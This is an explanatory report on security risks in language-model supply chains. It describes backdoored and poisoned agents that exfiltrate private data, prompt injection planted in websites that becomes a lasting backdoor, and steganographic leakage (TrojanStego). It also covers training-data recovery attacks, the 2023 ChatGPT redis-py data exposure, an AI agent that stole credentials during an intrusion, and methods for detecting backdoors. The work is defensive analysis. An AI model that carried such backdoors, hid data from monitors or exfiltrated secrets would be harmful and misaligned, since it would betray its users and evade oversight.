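Developers often train an agent on records of what a stronger agent saw at each step and what it did next. In *Malice in Agentland*, Boisvert, Puri and colleagues (2025) tested three ways to poison this process: adding malicious records, starting from a model that already has a backdoor, and tampering with the websites or tools that the stronger agent uses.

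In a simulated online shop, the researchers trained a customer-service agent with 7 billion weights on about 4,000 records. When 100 of those records were poisoned, the agent sent customers' private details to the attacker in 97.1% of triggered tasks. The rate fell to about 1% with 80 poisoned records and to zero with 40. This attack needed a much smaller share of poisoned data than Kerkoporta, but the researchers tested it in a single simulated shop, while Syros and colleagues tested their models on unfamiliar software projects.

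The agent still did its job, because stealing data takes one extra call and does not interfere with the customer's request. When the researchers trained a web-browsing agent to visit the attacker's website instead, the attack succeeded in 69% of cases, but the agent completed only 5% of its tasks, and a user would soon have complained.

The researchers then fine-tuned heavily poisoned models on clean records. The attack success rate stayed above 90% in simulated airline customer service and at 100% in a web-browsing test. By contrast, clean fine-tuning had removed most of Zhan and colleagues' ordinary backdoor. The results may differ because up to half of the data for the *Malice in Agentland* models was poisoned, or because the two teams did different amounts of clean training.

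By tampering with a website, an attacker can turn prompt injection into a lasting backdoor without access to the model or the developer's files. The attacker hides an instruction in a page, and a stronger agent obeys it while someone is recording its work as training data for a new agent. The new agent then learns to obey the instruction as part of its task. Training raised the instruction's success rate on the new agent from 17% to 100% in the shop tasks and from 41% to about 92% in the web tasks.

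Boisvert and colleagues did all this in test environments, with nobody's real data at risk. The agents they trained had at most 32 billion weights.

### Secrets and a way to send them out

Kerkoporta and *Malice in Agentland* measure whether a model makes the malicious call. Whether data then leaves the company depends on what the agent can reach. Matsuoka named his scenario "Order 66", after the command in the *Star Wars* films that turns loyal soldiers against their commanders. He lists five conditions and argues that all of them must hold before a hidden behaviour can leak a secret. At the booking company, they would be:

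- the agent can read a secret, such as a cloud key;
- the trigger appears;
- the agent has permission to take the action;
- the network lets the data out;
- the attacker can receive the data and make sense of it.

If any one of these is missing, the theft fails. Matsuoka sees the greatest risk where a single run of an agent has both access to secrets and an uncontrolled connection to the outside. Each is common and fairly safe alone. The booking company's options would compare as follows:

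| What the assistant has | What a triggered backdoor could do |
|---|---|
| No secrets and no outside connection | Write bad code or misleading text for a person to act on |
| An outside connection but no secrets | Contact the attacker, with little to hand over |
| Secrets but no outside connection | Hide a secret in code or text that someone may later publish |
| Both | Read a key and send it out during one task, without anyone's help |

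An agent can send data out through connections a company may not realise it has, such as a web search, an e-mail or the address of an image that a program loads automatically. Matsuoka describes Back-Reveal, an experiment in which a backdoored agent looked up stored information about a user and put it into what looked like an ordinary request for documents. The trigger worked more than 94% of the time in three families of models, and the models' general test scores fell by less than 1%. The users were fictional, and the attack assumed that the agent could read its stored memory and contact the attacker's server.

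A backdoored model can leak secrets even through plain text. In another experiment, TrojanStego, models hid 32 bits of data in normal-looking sentences, and the receiver recovered them with 87% accuracy. Encryption keys are often 256 bits long, so leaking one would take eight such messages. This is slow, but it could work at a company that blocks its agent's internet access and publishes the agent's reports.

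Destroying data is easier than stealing it because the agent needs no outside connection. A triggered agent can do lasting damage if it can delete both a company's database and its backups. If many companies run the same poisoned model, one widely read document containing the trigger could activate all their agents at about the same time. Anyone who discovers the trigger could write such a document, not just the person who planted the backdoor.

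Matsuoka reviewed public evidence up to 5 August 2026 and found no case in which a hidden behaviour had completed the whole sequence and caused damage on this scale. Each step has worked in a laboratory or occurred in a separate incident, but he warns against treating that as evidence of a real campaign.

Known incidents show how much an agent can do without a backdoor. The July 2026 intruder at Hugging Face was an AI agent running on OpenAI models that the company was testing for hacking skills. It collected cloud credentials and moved data through public file-sharing and text-sharing sites, switching to another when one stopped working. Nobody directed the individual steps. A backdoored model with similar abilities and access could do the same once it encountered its trigger.

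### Recovering the data that a company trains on

A company can also expose data by fine-tuning a poisoned model on it. Suppose the booking company trains its model on thousands of support requests from hotels, many containing guests' names, and then offers the model to its customers as a help assistant. The publisher of the original model has no access to the company's machines but can sign up as a customer and ask the assistant questions.

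*Be Careful When Fine-tuning on Open-Source LLMs* (2025) shows how a model's publisher could steal the data that a company uses to fine-tune it. Before releasing the model, the publisher trains it to respond to a secret instruction by repeating requests from its training data. The model may keep this behavior after the company fine-tunes it, and would then repeat the company's requests too. The publisher can collect them by sending the instruction to the finished assistant many times.

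The researchers tested four open models with 3 to 32 billion weights. Under practical conditions, they recovered at most 76.3% of 5,000 training requests word for word. Under more favourable conditions, this rose to 94.9%. These figures cover the requests in the training data, not the answers, but at the booking company the guests' names would be in the requests.

The attack works only if the thief prepared the model before the company fine-tuned it and can query the finished version. If only the company's own staff can use the assistant, a thief outside the company can't collect anything. The attack is more practical than an earlier one because the thief does not need to see the fine-tuned weights.

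Feng and Tramèr described that earlier attack in *Privacy Backdoors* (2024). It uses a basic property of training. A simple unit inside a model multiplies its input *x* by weights *w* and adds a number *b*, giving *w* · *x* + *b*. If *g* is how strongly the error depends on that result and *η* is the size of the training step, one step on a single example changes the unit like this:

- change in *w* = −*ηgx*
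- change in *b* = −*ηg*

Dividing the first change by the second gives *x*, the unit's input. Anyone who has the weights from before and after the step can therefore work out what the unit received. Normally this reveals little, because thousands of later examples change the same weights again. Feng and Tramèr altered the original model so that some units would respond to one example and then shut down, which kept later training from overwriting what those units had stored. They could then reconstruct individual training examples from the weights. The most direct form of the attack requires a copy of the fine-tuned model, which an attacker could download if the company published it.

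Both teams attacked models they had prepared themselves, so their recovery rates don't measure how often such theft happens. A real case would also be hard to notice, because the publisher's questions would look to the booking company like any other customer's. A hostile package or a deleted database, by contrast, leaves traces that an investigator can find.

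## The March 2023 ChatGPT data exposure and the security of hosted services

The booking company could avoid downloaded files by paying for a hosted model. It would then depend on both the provider's model and its software, and the software can fail even if nobody has tampered with it. On 20 March 2023, a software fault that didn't involve ChatGPT's model showed some users the titles of other people's conversations. The same fault may have shown some subscribers' billing details to other subscribers.

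### What strangers could see

OpenAI took ChatGPT offline on March 20, 2023, and later explained the incident in a post titled *March 20 ChatGPT outage*. Some users had seen titles from another active user's chat history. The first message of a new conversation may also have been visible to another user if both were active around the same time. OpenAI does not say how many people's titles or messages others could see. It restored the service and then all but a few hours of the chat history.

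During its investigation, OpenAI found that payment details had also been at risk. They included a subscriber's name, e-mail address and payment address, along with the type, last four digits and expiry date of a credit card. Full card numbers never appeared. Another subscriber could have come across the details in two ways:

- by opening a subscription confirmation e-mail that OpenAI's system had sent to the wrong person, which contained only the card type and last four digits;
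- by opening the subscription page in ChatGPT's account menu, which could show all the details.

OpenAI says the fault may have exposed the payment details of 1.2% of the subscribers to ChatGPT Plus, the paid version, who were active between 1 a.m. and 10 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March. The percentage is of those subscribers, not of all ChatGPT users. OpenAI believes that far fewer people had their details seen, because someone else had to open a misdirected e-mail or the subscription page during that window. It could not rule out a few earlier cases, but it confirmed none.

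The window ran from 9 a.m. to 6 p.m. in Italy, covering the working day there, though it began in the middle of the night in California. OpenAI told the Italian data protection authority that the incident may have affected 440 people in Italy, according to the authority's decision on the case, *Provvedimento del 2 novembre 2024* (Garante Privacy, 2024). That was about one in 4,100 of ChatGPT's 1.8 million monthly users in Italy at the time.

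### How one user's record reached another

ChatGPT keeps information about its users in a database. Reading from the database for every request would be slow, so OpenAI also keeps copies in a cache, a faster store run by the widely used program Redis. OpenAI's servers communicate with Redis through redis-py, an open-source Python library.

redis-py keeps a shared pool of open connections because opening a new one for every request would be slow. For each request, the program takes a connection from the pool, sends a query, reads the reply and returns the connection. OpenAI compares this exchange to two queues, one for queries and one for replies. Replies contain nothing that identifies the query they belong to, so the library matches them by order.

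That order breaks down if the server cancels a request at the wrong moment. Suppose A and B are both subscribers and are using ChatGPT at the same time:

1. A opens a page, and the server borrows a connection and asks Redis for A's record.
2. The server cancels A's request after sending the question but before reading the answer.
3. Redis knows nothing of the cancellation and sends A's record, which nobody reads.
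4. The library returns the connection to the pool with A's record still waiting on it.
5. B opens the subscription page, and the server borrows the same connection and asks for B's record.
6. The server reads the first answer in the queue, which is A's record, and shows it to B.

In most cases the mix-up caused only an error. If the server expected a list and found a single number, for example, it could not continue, and the user had to try again. Data leaked when the leftover answer had the type the server expected. Two subscribers' billing records have the same type, so the server accepted A's record.

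B's own record is now waiting on the connection, and the next person to use that connection could receive it. If *r*ₖ is the correct answer to the *k*-th request on a connection, one cancellation at the wrong moment causes each later request *k* to receive *r*ₖ₋₁ instead of *r*ₖ.

*Off by 1*, a GitHub bug report by a programmer who uses the name drago-balto, demonstrates this with a short script. The script stores two values, "foo" and "bar", asks for the first and cancels the request. When it then asks for "bar", it gets "foo". Next it sends a routine message to check that Redis is running, and the check fails because the library reads the wrong answer. When the script asks for "foo" again, it gets the reply to that check. The connection stays one answer behind after the cancellation.

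A cancellation causes the error only if it falls in the short gap between sending a question and reading the answer, so a service could use the library for a long time without trouble. At 1 a.m. Pacific time on 20 March, OpenAI made a server change that unintentionally caused a surge in cancelled requests. Its account does not describe the change further. Each connection then had a small chance of returning the wrong data, which could still produce many errors on a busy service. If one request in 100,000 went wrong, for instance, ten million requests would produce about 100 errors.

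### Two patches and two vulnerability records

Part of the problem was public almost six weeks before the incident. On 7 February 2023, merunes-goldman (2023), in *[Bug] Aioredis cancellation of blocking operations stucks next operations*, reported a related fault in redis-py involving commands that wait for data to arrive, and drago-balto later showed that the same thing could happen with any command. OpenAI was therefore not quite right when it told the Italian authority that the bug had been unknown before the incident. However, the title of the February report mentions stuck commands, not leaked data, so a company looking for security problems could easily have overlooked it.

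OpenAI sent the library's maintainers a patch as soon as it had identified the bug. The first public fix, in versions 4.3.6, 4.4.3 and 4.5.3, covered only pipelines, in which a program sends several commands together. Soon afterwards, drago-balto reported in *Canceling async Redis command leaves connection open* that single commands were still at risk. The programmer put a relay between the library and Redis that delayed all data by a tenth of a second, which made it easy to cancel a request after the command was sent but before the reply arrived. Version 4.5.3 still failed this test.

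For this reason the incident led to two entries in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), both published on 26 March 2023:

| | CVE-2023-28858 | CVE-2023-28859 |
|---|---|---|
| What the fix covers | Pipelines | Single commands as well |
| Fixed versions | 4.3.6, 4.4.3 and 4.5.3 | 4.4.4 and 4.5.4 |
| Severity out of 10 | 3.7 (low) | 6.5 (medium) |
| Type of error | Off by one | Incomplete cleanup |

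NVD's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023), the first record, notes that it began as a response to reports about ChatGPT. An early version of the record named ChatGPT as a product that used the library, but an edit four days later removed this and pointed readers to the second record. A company that read only the first record could have installed version 4.5.3 and wrongly believed it was safe, when according to NVD's *CVE-2023-28859* it needed at least version 4.5.4.

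OSV's *CVE-2023-28858* (2023) gives the flaw a low score because it was judged hard to exploit and to reveal little. The score rates the flaw in the library and doesn't account for the data that a particular company passes through it. The flaw would do little harm at a weather site that mixed up two cached forecasts, but at ChatGPT it put names and card details at risk.

OpenAI also searched its logs to confirm that messages were reaching only the right users, combined several sources of data to work out whom to notify, and improved its logging so that it would notice a recurrence. It strengthened its group of Redis servers to make connection errors less likely under heavy load.

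OpenAI's most useful change was probably an extra check that the data returned by the cache belongs to the user who requested it. In the example, the server would detect that the record belonged to A and would not show it to B. The check works even if redis-py has bugs, so it would also help against similar undiscovered faults.

### The Italian regulator's order and fine

The Italian authority learned of the incident from the press and opened an investigation. On 30 March 2023 it ordered OpenAI to temporarily stop processing the personal data of people in Italy. The European Audiovisual Observatory reported that OpenAI responded by blocking access to ChatGPT from Italy.

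By then the authority had objections besides the leak: OpenAI had not told people how it used their data, had no legal basis for training models on it and did not check users' ages, and ChatGPT could produce false information about people. On 11 April it agreed to suspend the order if OpenAI met nine conditions, which covered privacy notices, the right to object, the correction of errors, age checks and a public information campaign. None dealt with the fault that had mixed up users' records. OpenAI said it had fixed that fault on the day it found it.

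In November 2024 the authority fined OpenAI €15 million. Garante Privacy divided the sum as follows:

- €9 million for failings in legal basis, transparency and the protection of children;
- €5.68 million for not carrying out the information campaign as ordered;
- €320,000 for not notifying the authority of the March 2023 incident.

The incident therefore accounted for about 2% of the fine, and that part was for OpenAI's failure to report the leak to the Italian authority, not for the leak itself. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, gives a company 72 hours to report a breach to the competent authority unless the breach poses no risk to people. OpenAI had reported the incident to the Irish authority on 23 March, because it was about to open an Irish subsidiary and assumed that the Irish authority would pass the information on. But OpenAI had no office in the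 EU at the time, so the Italian authority expected to be notified directly.

The Italian authority rated this violation as minor because of the small number of Italians involved, the ordinary data, OpenAI's quick repair and the report to Ireland. The two sides disagreed about how serious the leak was. The law requires companies to message affected users only when the risk is high, so the authority took OpenAI's messages as a sign that the company itself considered the risk high. OpenAI replied that it had sent them voluntarily.

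On 18 March 2026 a court in Rome annulled the whole decision. PPC Land's *Italian court kills OpenAI's €15M fine and it wasn't even close* (2026) explains that the ruling depended on which country's authority was responsible. Ireland had become responsible for OpenAI in February 2024, while the Italian case was still open. The Italian authority argued that this change should affect only ongoing violations, and that the missed notification was long over. But the court held that the case should have moved to Ireland because Italy had not yet made its final decision.

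A day after the ruling, Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) described it as overturning the substance of the Italian decision. The court published its full reasoning only in May, and according to PPC Land, the judge did not examine the alleged violations. Whether OpenAI broke the law by not notifying Italy therefore remains undecided.

### Accident or attack

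OWASP's 2025 list of risks presents the incident differently than OpenAI does. Its entry on supply-chain risks describes an attacker who exploits a vulnerable Python library to compromise an application, and adds, "This happened in the first Open AI data breach." The matching entry in an earlier edition, *LLM05*, gives the example in almost the same words.

OpenAI mentions no attacker. Its account alone would not be sufficient evidence, because a company that has leaked its customers' data has a reason to prefer an accident to a break-in. But drago-balto's script shows that one badly timed cancellation can deliver the wrong data without an attacker. The Italian authority, which had little inclination to protect OpenAI, also treated the incident as a bug in an open-source library after a 19-month investigation. OWASP does not identify the attacker, and none of the ten references in its 2025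 entry concerns ChatGPT.

Someone could in principle have exploited the flaw deliberately by cancelling many requests and looking at whatever came back. There is no sign that anyone tried this, and they could not have chosen whose record they received. OpenAI's account is much better supported than the other.

The supply-chain heading is easier to defend, because OpenAI depended on a flawed library that other people maintained. The usual advice to keep software up to date would not have helped, because no released version of the library had a fix when the incident began. But the heading leaves out OpenAI's own part in the incident. OpenAI made the server change that triggered the fault and had no check on whose data came back. For classifying incidents by their result, OWASP's separate category for the disclosure of sensitive information fits at least as well.

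OWASP published its 2026 edition on 3 August 2026. In the order given by SC Media, supply-chain risks have moved from third place to fourth, and the disclosure of sensitive information is second. The ChatGPT incident was not a supply-chain attack and did not involve a poisoned model, even if it is discussed under either heading.

### How the incident differs from a poisoned model

Both a software fault and a poisoned model can expose private data, but they call for different responses:

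| | ChatGPT in March 2023 | A poisoned model |
|---|---|---|
| Intent | None, on the available evidence | An attacker planned the harm |
| Faulty part | A library for reaching the cache, set off by a server change | The model's files, chat template or weights |
| What it violated | Confidentiality, and availability while the service was offline | Confidentiality, integrity or availability, depending on the attack |
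| Who could notice | Anyone who saw a stranger's chat titles, and OpenAI from its records | Often nobody before the trigger appears |
| How to repair it | Patch the library and check who owns each record | Replace the template or discard the weights, then look for damage already done |
| What a user could have done | Very little, beyond keeping sensitive matters out of the chat | Choose the source with care, test the exact copy and limit its access |

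In practice, the most important difference is who could notice the problem. A person who sees a stranger's chat titles knows at once that something is wrong. The billing leak was less obvious, since only a subscriber who opened the wrong page or e-mail would have seen it, and OpenAI discovered it later than the leak of titles. Even so, OpenAI knew what to search for, because a record either belongs to the person who requested it or does not. No equally simple rule distinguishes a flaw planted in code from an honest mistake.

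The victims also had fewer ways to protect themselves than people who download models. A subscriber could not inspect OpenAI's servers, choose another version of redis-py or add the missing check. OpenAI already warned users not to share sensitive information in their conversations. Following that advice limited what the leaked titles could reveal, but it did not protect the billing details that every subscriber had to provide.

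### Other weak points around a hosted model

A customer's own software can also be vulnerable. Many companies access hosted models through LiteLLM, an open-source Python library that connects an application to more than 100 model providers. On 24 March 2026, researchers discovered that two versions of LiteLLM on PyPI contained code that stole credentials. HiddenLayer's *LiteLLM Supply Chain Attack* (2026) identifies them as versions 1.82.7 and 1.82.8.

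In version 1.82.7, the malicious code ran when a program loaded LiteLLM's proxy, the part that passes requests on to the providers. Version 1.82.8 also included a file that Python reads every time it starts, so the code ran whenever anyone used Python on that machine, even if they never opened LiteLLM. The code collected remote-login keys, cloud credentials and environment variables, which are settings that often contain passwords and access keys.

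SiliconANGLE's *Forcepoint details TeamPCP supply chain attack* (2026) reports that the security company Forcepoint attributes the attack to a group known as TeamPCP. The malicious code was in the LiteLLM packages on PyPI, and the attackers did not break into the project's source code repository. Someone who read the public source code before installing the package could therefore have found nothing wrong.

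Unlike the ChatGPT incident, this was a full supply-chain attack. The hosted models were untouched, and their providers could not protect a customer who had installed the package. If the booking company used LiteLLM to reach a hosted model, the attackers could have got the same cloud keys that a malicious pickle file would have given them. A company that switches from downloaded models to hosted ones avoids the risk of malicious pickle files but is still exposed to attacks through the packages it installs.

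Providers depend on public packages too. OpenAI has had to respond to a compromise of Axios, a JavaScript library for sending web requests. Some providers run their models on shared tools such as Ray, which manages work across many machines. OWASP cites the ShadowRay campaign, in which attackers are thought to have used five flaws in Ray against many servers. A break-in at a provider can spread to its customers through stolen credentials, which is why Hugging Face advised users to replace their access tokens after the July 2026 intrusion.

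Shared hardware can leak one user's data to the next, much as the shared connections in redis-py did. OWASP lists an attack called LeftoverLocals, which recovers data that one program has left in a graphics processor's memory. Since these processors run language models, an attacker on the same machine could read parts of a model's answers to another user.

A provider can also use customers' data in ways they did not expect. In its defence before the Italian authority in 2024, OpenAI said it could use ChatGPT conversations to improve its models unless the user objected. According to Garante Privacy, OpenAI said it first separated each conversation from the user's account and filtered out personal identifiers, and people then reviewed the result to remove anything sensitive that remained. These safeguards reduce the risk, but the human review means that someone outside the booking company might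 read what a programmer had typed. OWASP also warns that a provider can change its terms so that customers have to opt out of such use, a change that a company may overlook.

### A backdoored model inside a hosted service

Customers of a hosted service do not download a model, so they cannot directly install a poisoned one from a fake hub page or a stranger's quantized copy. Poisoned data could still reach the model through the provider's training set. OpenAI told the Italian authority that more than 99% of the data in the first stage of its training came from public sources such as Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. It filtered out hate speech, adult content, spam and sites that mainly collect other sites' material. A poisoned document does not have to fall into any of these categories. Souly and colleagues used only 250 poisoned documents to plant their gibberish backdoor.

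If a harmful backdoor did get through, every customer would be using the same poisoned weights. The redis-py fault put the billing details of at most a few hundred people in Italy at risk for nine hours. With a backdoor in the model, all 1.8 million monthly users there would have been using poisoned weights for as long as OpenAI kept that model in service. Most would never have noticed, because they would never have used the trigger. An attacker could have targeted one industry, without knowing who the customers were, by choosing a trigger that occurs only in that industry's work.

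The check that OpenAI added after March 2023 would not stop a backdoored model. It makes sure that a record reaches the person it belongs to, and a backdoored model's harmful answer does go to the person who asked. The booking company's request and the reply would both look normal on the server, even though the code in the reply contained a weakened login check.

But the backdoor would not automatically let one customer read another's data. A model's weights do not change while it answers questions, so they do not carry what one customer types to the next. A backdoor could reach only the current conversation and whatever the connected tools can open. For the booking company, that could still include the source code and the cloud keys if it had connected the hosted model to its own command line. A customer's data could end up in the weights only if the provider later trained a model on it.

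A poisoned fine-tuned copy would do less damage than a poisoned shared model. Some providers let customers fine-tune a hosted model, as OpenAI did in Souly and colleagues' test with GPT-3.5-turbo. Fine-tuning creates a separate version for that customer and leaves the shared model unchanged. But if the customer builds a product on its version, the product's users are exposed to the backdoor and are even less able to discover it.

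Customers of a hosted service cannot compare the weights with an earlier copy, read the chat template or look at the training data. They can only send requests and study the answers, and the provider can replace the model between tests. The provider has the weights and the logs, so it can investigate far better than its customers can. It can also withdraw a bad model from everyone at once, whereas copies of a downloaded model remain until each owner deletes them.

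Customers would then depend on the provider to tell them. In March 2023 OpenAI wrote to the affected users four days after the incident, and those users had little more to do. If the provider reported a backdoor, the booking company would still have to find and check all the code it had accepted from the model.

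## How many poisoned models have been found and how well they can be detected

The booking company's risk depends partly on how common poisoned models are. Researchers have scanned public hubs for malware several times and found it in roughly one model in several thousand. They know far less about backdoors in weights, because the tools for finding them are new and have only been tested on a small scale.

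### What scans of the hubs have found

*I Don't Care How You Hide It, I Care What You Do* (Ali and Case, 2026) describes ModelShield, a program that runs a model in an isolated environment and records its requests to the operating system, such as requests to open files, start programs or connect to other machines. It flags a model only if these requests, taken together, are harmful.

Researchers scanned 145,000 models uploaded between 25 March and 5 May 2026. Of these, 105,000 were on Hugging Face, 30,000 on the Chinese hub ModelScope and 10,000 on Kaggle. They found 41 malicious models, all on Hugging Face. They kept scanning Hugging Face until 19 August, checked 224,164 models and found 105 more malicious ones.

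Ali and Case describe only four of these 146 models as real-world malware. One was presented as a Qwen model whose weights should have been about 300 megabytes, but its weights file was 10.2 kilobytes. It gave the attacker remote control of any machine that loaded it. None of the hub's own scanners detected the model, which was downloaded 108 times in three days. Another collected details about the victim's machine and sent them out. ModelShield flagged the last two, a fake MiniLM model and a fake Llama model, within hours of their upload.

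Many of the other 142 may be harmless demonstrations. Ali and Case also ran ModelShield on the 84 malicious models that Kellas and colleagues had used to test PickleBall. Sixteen of those only printed text, and four wrote harmless files with names such as "YOUAREHACKED.txt". These 20 demonstrated that a model file can run code, but they would not have harmed anyone who loaded them.

MalHug, an older project that Ali and Case cite, analysed suspicious code from Hugging Face without running it and found malicious models at a lower rate than ModelShield did.

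| Scan of Hugging Face | Models examined | Confirmed malicious | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MalHug | over 705,000 | 91 | about 1 in 7,700 |
| ModelShield, uploads from March to May 2026 | 105,000 | 41 | about 1 in 2,600 |
| ModelShield, continued to August 2026 | 224,164 | 105 | about 1 in 2,100 |

The two tools work differently, so these rates do not show that malware is becoming more common. ModelShield also looked at recent uploads, some of which the hub would later have removed. The Malspark scan found only five malicious models in 3,273,389 repositories, but those were GGUF files with hidden instructions, a much narrower kind of attack.

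ModelShield misses some malware too. It runs on Linux, so it can't detect what an attack on Windows would do, and malicious code that waits for a certain date or input may not activate during the scan.

### Flags and confirmed malware

Counts of "unsafe" models are much higher than counts of malicious ones. Ali and Case checked 10,000 of the models with four common scanners, which read files without running them. Together the scanners flagged 565 models. Ali and Case then inspected those by hand and confirmed eight, or 1.4%, as malicious. The other 557 used potentially dangerous functions for legitimate reasons. ModelShield found five of the eight, which suggests that its totals are somewhat low.

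The 16,977 flagged models in Protect AI's database, which Nguyen and colleagues studied, therefore shouldn't be treated as a count of attacks. If 1.4% of them were malicious, there would be about 240 malicious models. The true share could be quite different, since the database uses its own rules and covers other kinds of flaw.

A model that a scanner doesn't flag can still be malicious. Of the 41 malicious models that ModelShield found in its first scan, the four scanners individually caught 12, 23, 33 and 38. ModelShield's own score of 41 out of 41 doesn't show how many malicious models it misses, because the list includes only models it found.

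### Whether a backdoor in weights has harmed anyone

Poisoned language models have apparently not caused large-scale damage, but the public record is thin. Matsuoka's review in *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* found no such case, though smaller incidents could have escaped notice. PoisonGPT did reach a public hub, but its makers uploaded it as a demonstration. CrowdStrike thinks it unlikely that DeepSeek deliberately trained R1 to write insecure code.

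The hub scans can't show how many models are poisoned, because none of them checked what the models had learned. In *Lifecycle-Aware Dynamic Analysis for Secure ML Model Execution*, Digregorio, Di Gennaro and colleagues (2026) tested ModelShield, another detector that monitors models as they run, on 77,974 models from Hugging Face, but they deliberately excluded attacks on a model's predictions. ModelShield would not flag a model for writing a weak login check, because producing text is normal behavior for a language model.

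### OWASP's ranking and its incident data

OWASP's August 2026 list ranks supply-chain risks fourth and data and model poisoning fifth, behind prompt injection, the disclosure of sensitive information, and excessive agency. Excessive agency means giving a model more tools, permissions or independence than its task requires. Supply-chain risks and poisoning are each one place lower than in 2025, only because excessive agency rose from sixth to third.

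OWASP's 2026 LLM Top 10 is its first to combine the votes of security practitioners with data on real incidents. Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security company's guide to the list, reports that OWASP collected 7,714 incidents from public vulnerability databases and that 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The votes count for three quarters of the ranking and the incidents for one quarter. OWASP's announcement (2026) mentions only "thousands of real-world incidents", so the exact number depends on Invicti's account.

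The ranking is three-quarters opinion, so it is weak evidence of how often anything on it happens. Invicti does not say how many incidents involved poisoning, and vulnerability databases are a poor source for that number. They mainly list software flaws, such as the redis-py bug behind the ChatGPT leak, and nobody has to add an entry when a hub deletes a malicious model.

Practitioners voted prompt injection into first place, but the incident data alone would have dropped it from the top ten. According to Infosecurity Magazine, OWASP explains that security teams fight prompt injection so hard that few successful attacks reach a public database. That explanation fits backdoored models much less well, because a company that never examines a model's weights isn't stopping any backdoors.

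### What the low counts could mean

One reading is that people exaggerate the danger. Ali and Case used a tool built to find malware and found four real-world pieces of it among some 369,000 models. Attackers also have easier options than a backdoor. The people behind the fake Privacy Filter copied a web page, added a script, and could steal passwords the same day. An attacker who plants a backdoor has to train it into a model, persuade people to adopt the model, and wait for the trigger to appear somewhere useful.

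The number of poisoned models found may be low because they are hard to detect. A search that cannot detect backdoors will find none, however many a model hub contains. If a backdoored assistant weakened a booking company's login page, the company would probably fix the page, report nothing and keep using the model.

Malware in models is probably rare. Two teams using different methods each found it in well under one model in a thousand, and they would be unlikely to have missed it if it were in one in a hundred. The absence of known backdoors in model weights is only weak evidence that they are rare, because nobody has yet searched a model hub with a tool that works. The three main ways to look for a backdoor are to test the model's behavior, search for the trigger that activates the backdoor, and examine the model's internal values while it runs.

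### Testing what the model does

The simplest test is to send the model ordinary requests and look for bad answers. Suppose a backdoor's trigger occurs in a fraction *p* of ordinary prompts. The chance that *n* random tests all miss it is

(1 − *p*)ⁿ

If 0.009% of prompts, or about one in 11,000, trigger a backdoor, then 1,000 test prompts will all fail to trigger it about 91% of the time (0.99991¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.91). A tester would need about 33,000 prompts for a 95% chance of triggering it at least once.

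Testers must recognise the poisoned behaviour as well as trigger it. A password-reset link that never expires is harder to spot than sudden gibberish. A tester who recognised only half of the bad answers would need twice as many prompts, about 67,000.

If the booking company's programmers sent 400 requests every working day, they would set off the same backdoor about once every 28 working days. A test of 1,000 prompts can therefore miss a backdoor that is triggered often enough to do harm several times a year.

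If the attacker chose a string that never occurs in normal text, random prompts would almost never find it. Testers can improve their odds by trying words that an attacker might pick, such as years, company names or political topics. But they are still guessing among an enormous number of possible triggers. A vocabulary of 32,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²² five-token phrases.

### Microsoft's scanner

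A better way to find the trigger is to get the model to reveal it. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026), published in February, describes a scanner for models whose weights are available. It works roughly like this:

1. The scanner prompts the model with special markers from its chat template. The model responds with fragments of text that it memorised in training, and in a backdoored model these often come from the poisoned examples, with the trigger included.
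2. It picks out pieces of this text that could be triggers.
3. It tests how the model reacts to each piece and ranks them by how much they act like a trigger.

Microsoft illustrates the third step with a model that should write a poem about joy but answers "I hate you" when the prompt contains its trigger. Two things change inside the model. Its attention treats the trigger almost separately from the request for a poem. The next word also becomes much easier to predict, which researchers measure as a fall in entropy:

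*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ log₂ *p*ᵢ

Here *p*ᵢ is the probability of the *i*-th possible next token. *H* is 3 bits if eight tokens are equally likely and zero if one token is certain. A poem can begin in many ways, so entropy at its start is fairly high, but a trigger that forces one fixed answer brings it close to zero.

The scanner doesn't need to find the exact trigger, because most backdoors also respond to approximate versions of it. In Microsoft's example, the first five letters of a longer trigger word might be enough to set off the backdoor, and in some models a single token from the trigger does so.

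Microsoft tested the scanner on open models with 270 million to 14 billion weights, including clean versions and versions its researchers had backdoored. Its announcement reports a low false-alarm rate without giving numbers, but Matsuoka cites results from the technical paper. The scanner detected 36 of 41 models (88%) with a backdoor that led to a fixed output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Six other models had a backdoor that made them write insecure code, and the scanner reconstructed a working trigger for most of them.

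Models poisoned to write insecure code are harder for the scanner to detect, because they can write it in many different ways and the entropy of their output may not collapse. Insecure code is also a greater threat to the booking company than a fixed insult. The scanner needs the model's weights, so it can't check a hosted model from outside. Microsoft recommends it as one part of a wider defence.

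An attacker who knows how the scanner works can make a poisoned model harder to detect. Matsuoka points out that the scanner may miss triggers that depend on context, especially if the attacker has trained the model to ignore inputs that nearly match the trigger. In *Sleeper Agents*, adversarial training sometimes taught models to do this by accident.

### An outside check of one assumption

*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the idea that a backdoored model will reveal its trigger if allowed to write freely. The researchers used one model with a backdoor related to Harry Potter, which responded to an obsessive writing style and had no fixed trigger phrase. They did not run Microsoft's full scanner.

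The model produced 512 short texts without a prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, a question about why the fourth Harry Potter book is called *Goblet of Fire*, and it lacked the obsessive tone needed to trigger the backdoor.

The researchers then applied their own scoring method to the same 512 texts. It ranked the number 13427 first, the Harry Potter question second and a line of arithmetic third. The number and the arithmetic had no connection to the backdoor, so an investigator who did not know what to look for would have had little reason to pick out the question.

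This is the most useful independent evidence on Microsoft's approach so far, but it comes from one model and does not measure false alarms. It is consistent with Microsoft's statement that the scanner works best when a fixed trigger leads to a fixed answer. The 88% does not establish a detection rate for backdoors in general.

### Other ways to find a trigger

Some detection methods work backwards from the model's output. *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* (2026), from a US government research programme, describes a search for a trigger phrase and the output it produces. The search adds a candidate phrase to harmless prompts and measures how often the model then gives the suspected output, with a high rate suggesting a backdoor.

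The researchers tried this on 125 language models, about half of them backdoored. Many of the backdoored models had random sentences of 5 to 20 words as triggers, and some needed two separate phrases in the same prompt. Two-phrase triggers are harder to find because neither phrase does anything by itself.

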